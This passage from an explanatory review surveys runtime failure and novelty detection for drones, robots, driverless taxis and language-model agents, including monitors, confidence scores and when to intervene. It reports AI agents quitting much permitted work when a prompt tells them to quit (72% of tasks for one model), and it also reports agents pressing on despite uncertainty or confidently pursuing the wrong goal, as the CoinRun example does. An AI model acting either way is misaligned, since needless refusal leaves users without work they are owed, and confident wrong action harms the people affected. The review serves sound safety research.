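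The fast detector raised false alarms when the scenery changed in harmless ways. In simulated driving, a version based on image embeddings detected 86% of the anomalies and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes. When Sinha and colleagues removed the routes with anomalies from the stored experience, false alarms rose to 57%, because the new streets looked different. The language model can dismiss such alarms, but a car that consults it about most new streets would spend much of its time in the slow, careful state.

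### Preparing the fallback in advance

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing points in the camera image. Another model lists general dangers in the area, such as "near human" or "high temperature". The system uses embeddings to compare descriptions of nearby places with each danger. It treats a place as hazardous if its description is closer to the danger than nearly all known safe descriptions are. It can therefore accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one, without having seen an accident.

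When a separate detector raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans a route to one of the landing points that avoids the hazardous places. The detector itself is not part of the system, so FORTRESS improves what happens after the switch but can't make the switch more timely. The two systems' average times on drone hardware show how much work it moves out of the emergency:

| Step | AESOP | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
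| Before the alarm: find landing points | Designers choose them | 5.8 s |
| Before the alarm: list possible dangers | Not used | 3.7 to 15.7 s |
| After the alarm: judge the scene | 3.1 to 18.9 s | 0.01 s |
| After the alarm: plan a route | 0.02 s | 1.3 s |

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. It failed when every roof had something dangerous on it. Ganai and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, which they had to adapt for the task. A planner based on AESOP avoided collisions but flew close to hazards such as a fire truck or a rooftop party. Another planner kept 4 meters away from every object it detected and often found no route.

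The hazard check's accuracy depends heavily on the embedding model. With the best embedding model for each setting, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe descriptions) was 0.97 for boats and 0.90 for a walking robot on a construction site, compared with 0.83 and 0.87 for the best language model asked directly. But the best embedding model for boats scored only 0.73 on the robot, and the best one for the robot scored only 0.72 on boats. A developer would need examples of unsafe scenes to know which to use.

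Ganai and colleagues assume that nearly every dangerous scene falls under a fairly short list of general dangers. This is more plausible than assuming designers can list every dangerous object. A language model may also encode the fact that people usually value vases, but not what a particular owner wants.

### Novelty against signs of failure

These systems first detect that a scene is unusual and then judge whether that matters. Another approach is to look for signs that the robot's own policy is failing. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The robots had learned by imitating demonstrations and planned short sequences of movements.

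The novelty score used random network distillation. Developers train one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed, using only observations from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations. For the other score, the researchers had the policy generate many possible movement plans for the same observation and measured their entropy. Entropy is fairly low when the plans follow two clear routes around an obstacle and high when they scatter in all directions.

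| Trigger | Balanced accuracy | Time of warning, as a share of the longest allowed run |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Scattered plans | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Warnings based on novelty appear less accurate than those based on scattered plans. They also come earlier on average across the five tasks, but only because of two tasks where novelty worked badly. Römer and colleagues marked novelty's warning times on those two tasks as unreliable because it either missed most failures or flagged most successful runs. On one of them, its average warning came after 2% of the run, with accuracy barely above guessing. On the other three tasks, novelty warned after 24% of the run on average, and scattered plans after 21%.

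When the system required both signals, it caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. When either signal was enough and the threshold was stricter, it caught 93% of failures and warned at 0.20, but flagged 57% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest the second rule where a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, X-VLA and the larger π0.5, using two scores. The first measured novelty with a Mahalanobis distance on the model's last-layer features. The second measured whether consecutive plans agreed. Each plan extends past the point where the next one is made, so the system can compare the unused end of the old plan with the start of the new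 one. The results below come from a large set of simulated tasks. Accuracy is the area under the precision-recall curve. The delay measure combines precision with the time of warning and counts a missed failure as a warning at the end, so lower is better.

| Trigger | X-VLA accuracy | X-VLA delay | π0.5 accuracy | π0.5 delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Inconsistent plans | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
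| Either | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Inconsistent plans were the more accurate signal for both models. Novelty had the better delay score for X-VLA but the worse one for π0.5. Inconsistent plans revealed robots that made fast, jerky movements, while novelty was better at catching robots that repeated the same failed action or fell back on a default movement. Computing both signals added only one to three milliseconds to each planning step.

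Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both signals can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They would probably also miss the agent that ran competently past the coin. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a consistency check to detect erratic behavior and a separate check for steady failures like these, in which a vision-language model judges from video whether the robot is making progress. The second check needs a longer period of observation, so it can't give much warning.

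Some developers also train detectors on past failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on successful and failed runs, then tests it on tasks not used in training. *FailureSpot* (2026) argues that noisy labels blur the difference between normal and failing behavior, and trains its detector to judge each moment of a run. Where failures are too dangerous to collect, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) learns from successes alone and lets the threshold change during a task. In Römer and colleagues' tests, its density-based score had an accuracy of 0.69 and a detection time of 0.35, later than either of their own signals.

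All these warning times are measured from the start of the run, so they don't show how long the robot had left before it did something irreversible. Seligmann and colleagues didn't mark a moment of failure because their robots could retry, which makes any such moment arbitrary. That is reasonable when a robot drops a block and can pick it up again, but not when it breaks a vase, because retrying can't undo the damage.

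### When a whole fleet asks at once

Hodge and colleagues distinguish situations outside a system's operational design domain (the conditions its safety case covers) from situations inside that domain that the training data covered poorly. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding.

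On December 20, 2025, a power outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The backlog delayed some replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said the cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all were at dark signals. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. According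 to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative also told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

The outage shows that one event can make many agents ask for help at the same time. It isn't evidence about how well OOD detectors work, because neither of Waymo's accounts mentions a novelty score. Plaut's proposal, in which one person supervises many agents, works best when their requests are spread out. If each of 829 cars independently had a 1% chance of needing help at a given moment, about eight would need it. An event that leaves every car needing help would produce 829 requests at once, even if every detector worked as intended.

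Even a modest rise in requests can overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose 20 workers can each handle one request a minute, for a total of 20. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive per minute, and the workers can keep up. If each car asks twice an hour, about 27 arrive per minute, and after half an hour 200 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait ten minutes.

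The cars' cautious mode made the delay worse, because a car that waits in a traffic lane blocks others. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car has not reached an acceptable fallback state if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't. Smith also cites pictures of the taxis blocking one another, and suggests that treating each car as independent makes such jams hard to clear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of taxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire, when clear roads matter most.

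Waymo says it designed its confirmation rules for an early, smaller deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which would let staff respond sooner. Both measures are specific to power outages, so a different citywide disruption could still fill the request queue before anyone noticed.

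## Language-model agents on long tasks

A language-model agent acts by writing text. At each step it reads its context, which contains the user's instructions and everything that has happened so far. It then writes some reasoning and a command to a tool, such as a search engine, a command line or a payment system. The software adds the tool's output to the context, and the next step begins. Such an agent can delete files or send money, so it needs a cautious mode as much as a drone does, but it is much harder to define what is unfamiliar to it.

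### No training set to compare with

The developer of an image classifier can store the features of every training image and measure how far a new image is from them. Someone who builds an agent on a commercial language model usually can't do this, because the training data are vast and the company doesn't publish them. Plaut also points out that these models learn in two stages. A situation may be absent from post-training, where developers teach the model to follow instructions, but common in the much larger pretraining data. Whether it counts as familiar depends on which stage the designer means.

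Full access to the training data would not be enough to decide whether a long context is out of distribution, because nearly every long context is new as a whole. If a 3,000-word context could plausibly have gone one of just two ways at every tenth word, it would have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible versions. A detector that flagged every context absent from training would flag nearly all of them, so a useful detector has to ignore most differences from the training data.

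The agent also writes part of its own input. If it misreads a file at step 5, the misreading is in its context from step 6 onward. Changing the agent's instructions or one of its tools therefore changes the distribution of everything that follows. A density-based anomaly score may even fall after a mistake, since a model tends to assign high probability to text it wrote itself.

For these reasons, most studies of language-model agents measure uncertainty instead of novelty, and Plaut recommends uncertainty as a proxy when the shift cannot be measured directly. However, uncertainty and novelty do not always occur together. An agent may be unsure in a familiar situation, as when a user asks it to write to "Alex" and has two contacts with that name, or confident in a new one, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

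In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to detect whether an agent's trajectory contained an error and find the step where it occurred. They started with about 32,000 sound trajectories from mathematics, reasoning, coding, web and household tasks. In each, they inserted an error, such as a wrong tool call, a pointless detour or continuing after the task was finished, and had a language model write the rest. Because the detector learned from labeled errors, its output isn't a novelty score.

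To test the detector on an unfamiliar domain, Liu and colleagues left household tasks out of its training. Its F1 score on those tasks, which combines precision and recall, was 83%, compared with 84% when training included them. The same model scored 71% without any of this training. Accuracy in locating the error fell more, from 53% to 38%, when household tasks were left out.

The detector may have transferred well because it learned to recognize the generating model's style. That model wrote the ending of every faulty trajectory, while the sound trajectories were originals. The image detectors that Lee and Kang tested had similarly learned to recognize datasets. Half the test trajectories were faulty, but if only 5% were, and the detector were 82% accurate on both faulty and sound ones, about four in five of its alarms would be false.

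### What token probabilities reveal

A language model computes a softmax probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), so the oldest out-of-distribution detector for classifiers, which uses these probabilities, can be applied without extra computation. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) studied these probabilities in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, in two phrasings, for a total of nearly 600,000 prompts. For each answer, they recorded the probability of the letter the model chose.

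A model's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, answers with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. The chat models were consistently overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But wrong answers still tended to have lower probabilities than right ones. A model that gave every right answer a probability of 90% and every wrong answer 80% would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would separate them perfectly.

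This ranking did improve with ability. The AUROC ranged from 0.52 for the least accurate model, Falcon 7B, to 0.86 for the most accurate, GPT-4 Turbo, and its correlation with accuracy across the 14 models was 0.83. When models could abstain and lost one or two points for each wrong answer, 20 labeled questions were enough to choose a threshold that raised scores substantially. Earlier work had found that models were well calibrated before chat training, so Plaut and colleagues conclude that this training distorts the information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it.

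All 14 models are now old, and the correlation gives some reason to expect better rankings from their successors. The test format is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to agents. Each question had one right answer and the model responded with a single token, so that token's probability reflected the model's confidence in its answer. When an agent writes a search query, the probability of each word depends partly on how many good ways there are to phrase the query, and no word's probability is the probability that the task will succeed.

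### Confidence halfway and at the end

The obvious alternative is to ask the agent how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested when these confidence reports become useful. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, searched the web and read pages to answer 646 questions from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, using up to 80 tool calls per attempt. At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also computed four scores from its token probabilities.

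At the end of a run, stated confidence separated failures from successes with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score averaged more than 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined stated confidence with the token-based scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

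Li and colleagues also report how thresholds on stated confidence would perform. The values in the last column below are approximate and are derived from their average failure rate of 62%.

| When checked | Alarm if confidence is below | Failures caught | Alarms that are correct | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80 | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90 | 96% | 64% | 88% |
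| At the end | 80 | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| At the end | 90 | 76% | 88% | 17% |

An agent that asked for help halfway through a run whenever its confidence was below 80% would interrupt nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded. Overconfidence is part of the problem, since the agents' average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Recalibration would bring confidence closer to the actual success rate, but it would not change the AUROC if the runs stayed in the same order.

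Perplexity is the token-based score closest to a density score, since it is high when the model assigns its own text low probability. For one of the five models, DeepSeek-V3.2, perplexity averaged over the whole run ranked runs backwards, with AUROCs between 0.27 and 0.39, so failed runs tended to contain more predictable text than successful ones. Repetition may partly explain this, as it did for the antonym pairs in the text benchmarks, because a stuck agent tends to repeat itself.

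### Changing direction

Li and colleagues propose path switching as the explanation, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched first for headmasters who had become ambassadors, then for the teachers of laureates, while its confidence fell from 70% to 65% and then 60%. The next search, at 55%, combined the clues and led to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels. A trigger set just below 60% would have stopped the agent at the search that solved the task.

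To measure how often agents switch approaches, the researchers looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Question difficulty doesn't account for the change, since a separate analysis of one model found that the AUROC rose after the last switch on easy, medium and hard questions. On medium questions, for example, it rose from 0.54 to 0.82.

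Two details weaken this explanation. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked the agent how likely its current step was to find relevant information, which need not predict whether the task will succeed. They also tried two other prompts about the final answer and got the same pattern for one model on two benchmarks. But in those prompts they asked for the chance of success if the agent continued on its current path, so an agent about to change paths could answer correctly without predicting the outcome.

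In Terminal-Bench's coding tasks, where agents work at a command line, stated confidence was more informative early in a run than on BrowseComp or Humanity's Last Exam, with halfway AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands leave lasting changes, so agents switch paths less often than on BrowseComp. But agents switched even less often on Humanity's Last Exam, in 37% of runs compared with 50% on Terminal-Bench, and early confidence was still a weak predictor there. The lasting changes may matter in themselves, since an early mistake that stays in the files is more likely to decide the outcome.

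Li and colleagues then compared two ways of using stated confidence. One method makes the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence drops below 80. The other lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90, restarts it with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For about the same number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks. The comparison did not include random restarts, a kind of baseline that proved hard to beat in CoinRun, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the confidence score.

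Restarting works because web searches have no side effects. If an agent has already sent a payment, even a reliable warning at the last step comes too late to prevent it. Li and colleagues tested an outside monitor, a newer model that read another agent's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better signal, with an AUROC of 0.93 against the monitor's 0.81.

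### Why good steps don't add up to a good forecast

An agent's confidence at each step is easy to collect, but multiplying these values can give the wrong probability that the whole task will succeed, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that includes its own experiments. For example, suppose a task has two steps that both succeed only if the same coin toss lands heads. The agent correctly gives each step a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance of completing the task is 50%. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the estimate for each step is still correct, but the true chance of completing the task is zero.

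In general, if two steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The confidence scores provide p₁ and p₂ but not ρ. This difficulty would disappear if a step counted as successful only when the task could still be completed afterward. But an agent can't observe whether the task can still be completed while it works, and estimating this is the designer's original problem.

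Lin and colleagues measured these effects in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents had up to 50 steps to do a chore. The researchers counted a step as an error if it increased the agent's distance from its goal, as measured by a built-in planner. At each step, the agents stated their confidence in the step and their chance of completing the task.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
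| Runs that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Stated minus actual chance of success, steps 1–10 | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Stated minus actual chance of success, steps 41–50 | +0.42 | +0.83 |
| Point in the run of the first error | 35% | 20% |
| Stated confidence in that step | 86% | 84% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

The first error came early, and few runs recovered from it. A trigger for caution would have had to fire around then, but the agents were about 85% confident in the mistaken step. Llama's average confidence across all steps was close to this, so its confidence did not make the error stand out.

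The step count predicted failure better than either agent's forecast. Successful runs end early and failing ones continue to the limit, so the count is informative, as a clock-like rule was in CoinRun. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29, which means they tended to give failing runs a higher chance of success than successful ones. That figure pools all steps, and Llama's stated chance of success rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 as its runs continued. Its forecasts might have scored higher if runs had been compared at the same step.

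The same drift appeared on much shorter tasks. On 300 trivia questions with a limit of six steps, an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, understated its chance of success by 0.17 at the first step and overstated it by 0.32 at the sixth. Recalibrating all the forecasts together made the average error very small but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen. However, it was overconfident at every step, and its calibration error was twice Qwen's.

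In ALFWorld, multiplying the success rates of Qwen's 50 steps gives a 14% chance of a run without errors, but the real figure was 27% because the steps were dependent. When Lin and colleagues multiplied stated confidences in chains of four unrelated questions, however, overconfidence in the individual answers accounted for about ten times as much of the error as dependence did. Better confidence scores would therefore help, but they can't make the multiplied estimate reliable.

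### Following risk through a graph

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report better early warnings in *From Sequence to Structure*. They argue that failures often begin many steps before the end of a run and spread through the later steps that depend on them. Their method, RUPA (relational uncertainty propagation for agents), turns a run into a graph. Each message, tool call or result is a node, and edges connect it to the recent events it seems to depend on, such as an earlier action it repeats or an error message it responds to.

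Each node has an uncertainty of its own. For the agent's text this is the entropy of its token probabilities, and for a tool's reply it reflects visible problems such as an error or an empty result. RUPA then computes a weighted average of the uncertainty P of the earlier nodes connected to the current one:

G = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = ρᵢ rᵢ × 0.8^(age − 1)

Here rᵢ is the strength of the type of connection, ρᵢ is a weight that the method estimates for that type, and age is the number of steps back. The full formula also adds a penalty for drifting away from the user's goal. By default, the strength is 0.85 for a response to feedback and 0.35 for a step that simply follows another. Suppose the current step responds to a failed tool call three steps back, with an uncertainty of 0.9, and follows an ordinary step with an uncertainty of 0.2. If the estimated weights are equal, the connections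 weigh 0.54 and 0.35, and G is 0.63. An average weighted only by age would be 0.47. RUPA adds most of this inherited risk to the current step's own uncertainty, so it still rates a fluent step as risky if that step builds on a failed one.

On complete runs, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of six models, though its lead over the best competitor was only 0.01 to 0.05. Ma and colleagues also cut runs short and found that RUPA's advantage was especially clear when it saw only a small or moderate part of them. This seems to conflict with *Last Step Matters*, but the studies differ in several ways:

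| | Li and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Web research and expert questions | Customer service, command-line work and general assistance |
| **Early detection tested on** | Five models, three benchmarks | One model, two benchmarks |
| **Scores compared** | Stated confidence and token-based scores | RUPA, token-based scores and three methods designed for agents |
| **AUROC on complete runs** | 0.85 on average for stated confidence | 0.58 to 0.86 for RUPA, depending on the model |

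RUPA's results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who also found useful early signals on Terminal-Bench, one of the two benchmarks in RUPA's early test. RUPA's main comparison left out stated confidence, which was Li and colleagues' best score. RUPA detected failure earlier than other methods but did not detect it well, since even with complete runs its AUROC for the model in the early test was 0.69 on Terminal-Bench and 0.74 on GAIA. Both studies give some support to looking for visible trouble, such as repeated failures, as well as the model's own doubt.

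In a preliminary test by Ma and colleagues, another score ranked runs backwards. On simulated airline and retail customer service, scoring runs by the probability of the agent's text gave AUROCs of 0.21 and 0.30. The text was usually more probable in the runs that failed, so these figures are well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, although Ma and colleagues describe them as close to it. The reversal may depend on the setup, because their main comparison gives 0.55 for the same model and score on the whole benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with such low figures.

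### How false alarms add up

A trigger that checks every step has many chances to fire by mistake. If each familiar step has a false-alarm rate α and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in T steps is

1 − (1 − α)ᵀ

If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate per step and false alarms are independent across steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-step task is 39.5%. To keep that chance at 5%, the rate per step has to be about 0.1%.

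| Steps in the task | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per step | The same, if alarms come in blocks of five steps | Rate per step that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 33.1% | 0.026% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86.6% | 0.005% |

The last column assumes that alarms at different steps are independent, but they rarely are, because consecutive steps share most of their context. An odd file name that triggers the detector at step 12 is still in the context at step 13. This correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks. The third column shows the effect when each alarm lasts for a block of five steps. In the extreme case, where a task triggers the alarm at every step or not at all, the chance of an alarm during a task is 1%, however long the task is.

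Correlation can also raise the share of tasks affected. If alarms never occurred twice in the same task, a rate of 1% per step would affect half of all 50-step tasks. Lin and colleagues note that without a model of the dependence, the only general guarantee is that the total risk is at most T times α, where T is the number of steps and α is the rate per step. Setting α at 0.1% therefore keeps the total risk within 5% over 50 steps, whatever the correlation, but is usually stricter than necessary. Measuring alarms over whole familiar tasks gives a more accurate threshold.

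A stricter threshold also misses more unfamiliar inputs. Checking only once per task avoids the accumulation of false alarms, but the timing of the check matters a great deal. If scores follow bell curves, a single check that interrupted 5% of successful runs would catch about 10% of failures at the halfway AUROC of 0.60 and about 43% at the final AUROC of 0.85. The latter figure is close to what Li and colleagues observed.

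### Whether acting now would help

A forecast of failure doesn't settle whether the agent should stop. Lin and colleagues argue that the switch should depend on "intervention advantage", the expected benefit of intervening now compared with carrying on:

A = E[U | intervene, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is everything that has happened so far and U is the value of the outcome, including any cost of the intervention. Suppose a success is worth 1, a harmless failure 0 and a leaked document −10, and that asking the user a question costs 0.1. In each of these situations, the agent has a 40% chance of failing if it carries on:

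| Situation | Value of continuing | Value of asking | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web, where asking raises the chance of success to 65% | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| About to email a confidential document, perhaps to the wrong person | −3.40 | 0.90 | +4.30 |
| Has just sent that email | −3.40 | −3.50 | −0.10 |

A threshold on the risk of failure can't distinguish these three situations, because the risk is the same in each. Thresholds work well only when intervening helps more as the risk rises. That is true for a classifier that can only answer or abstain at a fixed penalty, but often not for an agent. Waiting gives the agent more evidence about whether it needs help, but by then it may be too late for help to make a difference.

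This also suggests why interrupting the web-research agents did so little good. Many of them were about to change direction anyway, so the interruption used up steps and added little. Estimating the advantage of an intervention is harder than estimating risk, because the designer needs to know what would have happened both with and without it. Lin and colleagues say that methods and benchmarks for this are not yet standardized. A rough substitute is to check for doubt just before actions that the agent can't undo, but designers have to identify those actions, and some irreversible harms start with ordinary-looking commands.

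### Agents that may quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) let the agent judge when to be cautious. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The requests are harmless but leave out something important, such as which Alice Smith should get access for a delivery. Another language model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

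Twelve models attempted every task with three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting, and the second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third said the agent must quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. The third prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Permitting the agent to quit, without requiring it, raised safety by 0.17, which Bonagiri and colleagues attribute to a "compulsion to act".

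The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 |

Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average among the six proprietary models and rose by about 0.04 among the open-weight models, most of which seldom quit. Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of its tasks and remained almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This is plausible, since Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 1.05 out of 3 for helpfulness with the standard prompt. But that low score also means it had little helpfulness to lose, and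 an agent that does its tasks well would lose more by quitting them.

Plaut, a coauthor, acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control group that received a safety warning without the option of quitting. The prompt that orders the agent to quit also tells it to think about safety, and the published scores suggest that this matters. GPT-5 quit 17 of the 144 tasks, and its average safety score rose by 0.33. If quitting were the only cause, those 17 tasks would have had to gain an average of 2.8 points out of a possible 3. GPT-5 probably also acted more carefully in the tasks it completed. Llama 3.3 70B never quit when it merely had permission to, but its safety score still rose by 0.10, so the wording or chance can move the scores by that much.

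Whatever the cause, any developer can easily add the instruction to an agent's prompt today. But ToolEmu's tasks leave out information rather than present anything outside the model's training, and the prompt's examples of when to quit closely match those tasks, so the result is not evidence about OOD detection. An agent that recognizes an ambiguous name could still miss the equivalent of the vase.

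Quitting is also too drastic when the user could supply a missing detail. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes newer work on coding agents that ask a question when their instructions are incomplete, and on choosing which question to ask. In one approach, the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants. If the user could mean any of four people called Alice Smith, all equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two of the four are neighbors, asking whether she is a neighbor removes 1 bit, while asking for her address removes both. The agent asks only if the expected gain is worth the interruption. This works when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but when the agent is missing a fact, the user may not know it either.

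Agents can also respond to uncertainty without asking a person for help. Ma and colleagues had agents propose several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest RUPA score. Compared with choosing at random, this raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 10.5% to 21.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 22.5% to 27.0% for MiniMax-M2.7. However, the agent always takes one of its proposed actions, so the method offers no protection when all of them are harmful.

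An agent won't necessarily respond to a useful signal. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which robots controlled by language models tended to go ahead with instructions despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. They point out that the model may have registered the uncertainty while the part of the system that chooses actions didn't use it. If so, a better novelty score wouldn't change the agent's behavior unless the designers also connected it to a switch that the agent can't ignore.
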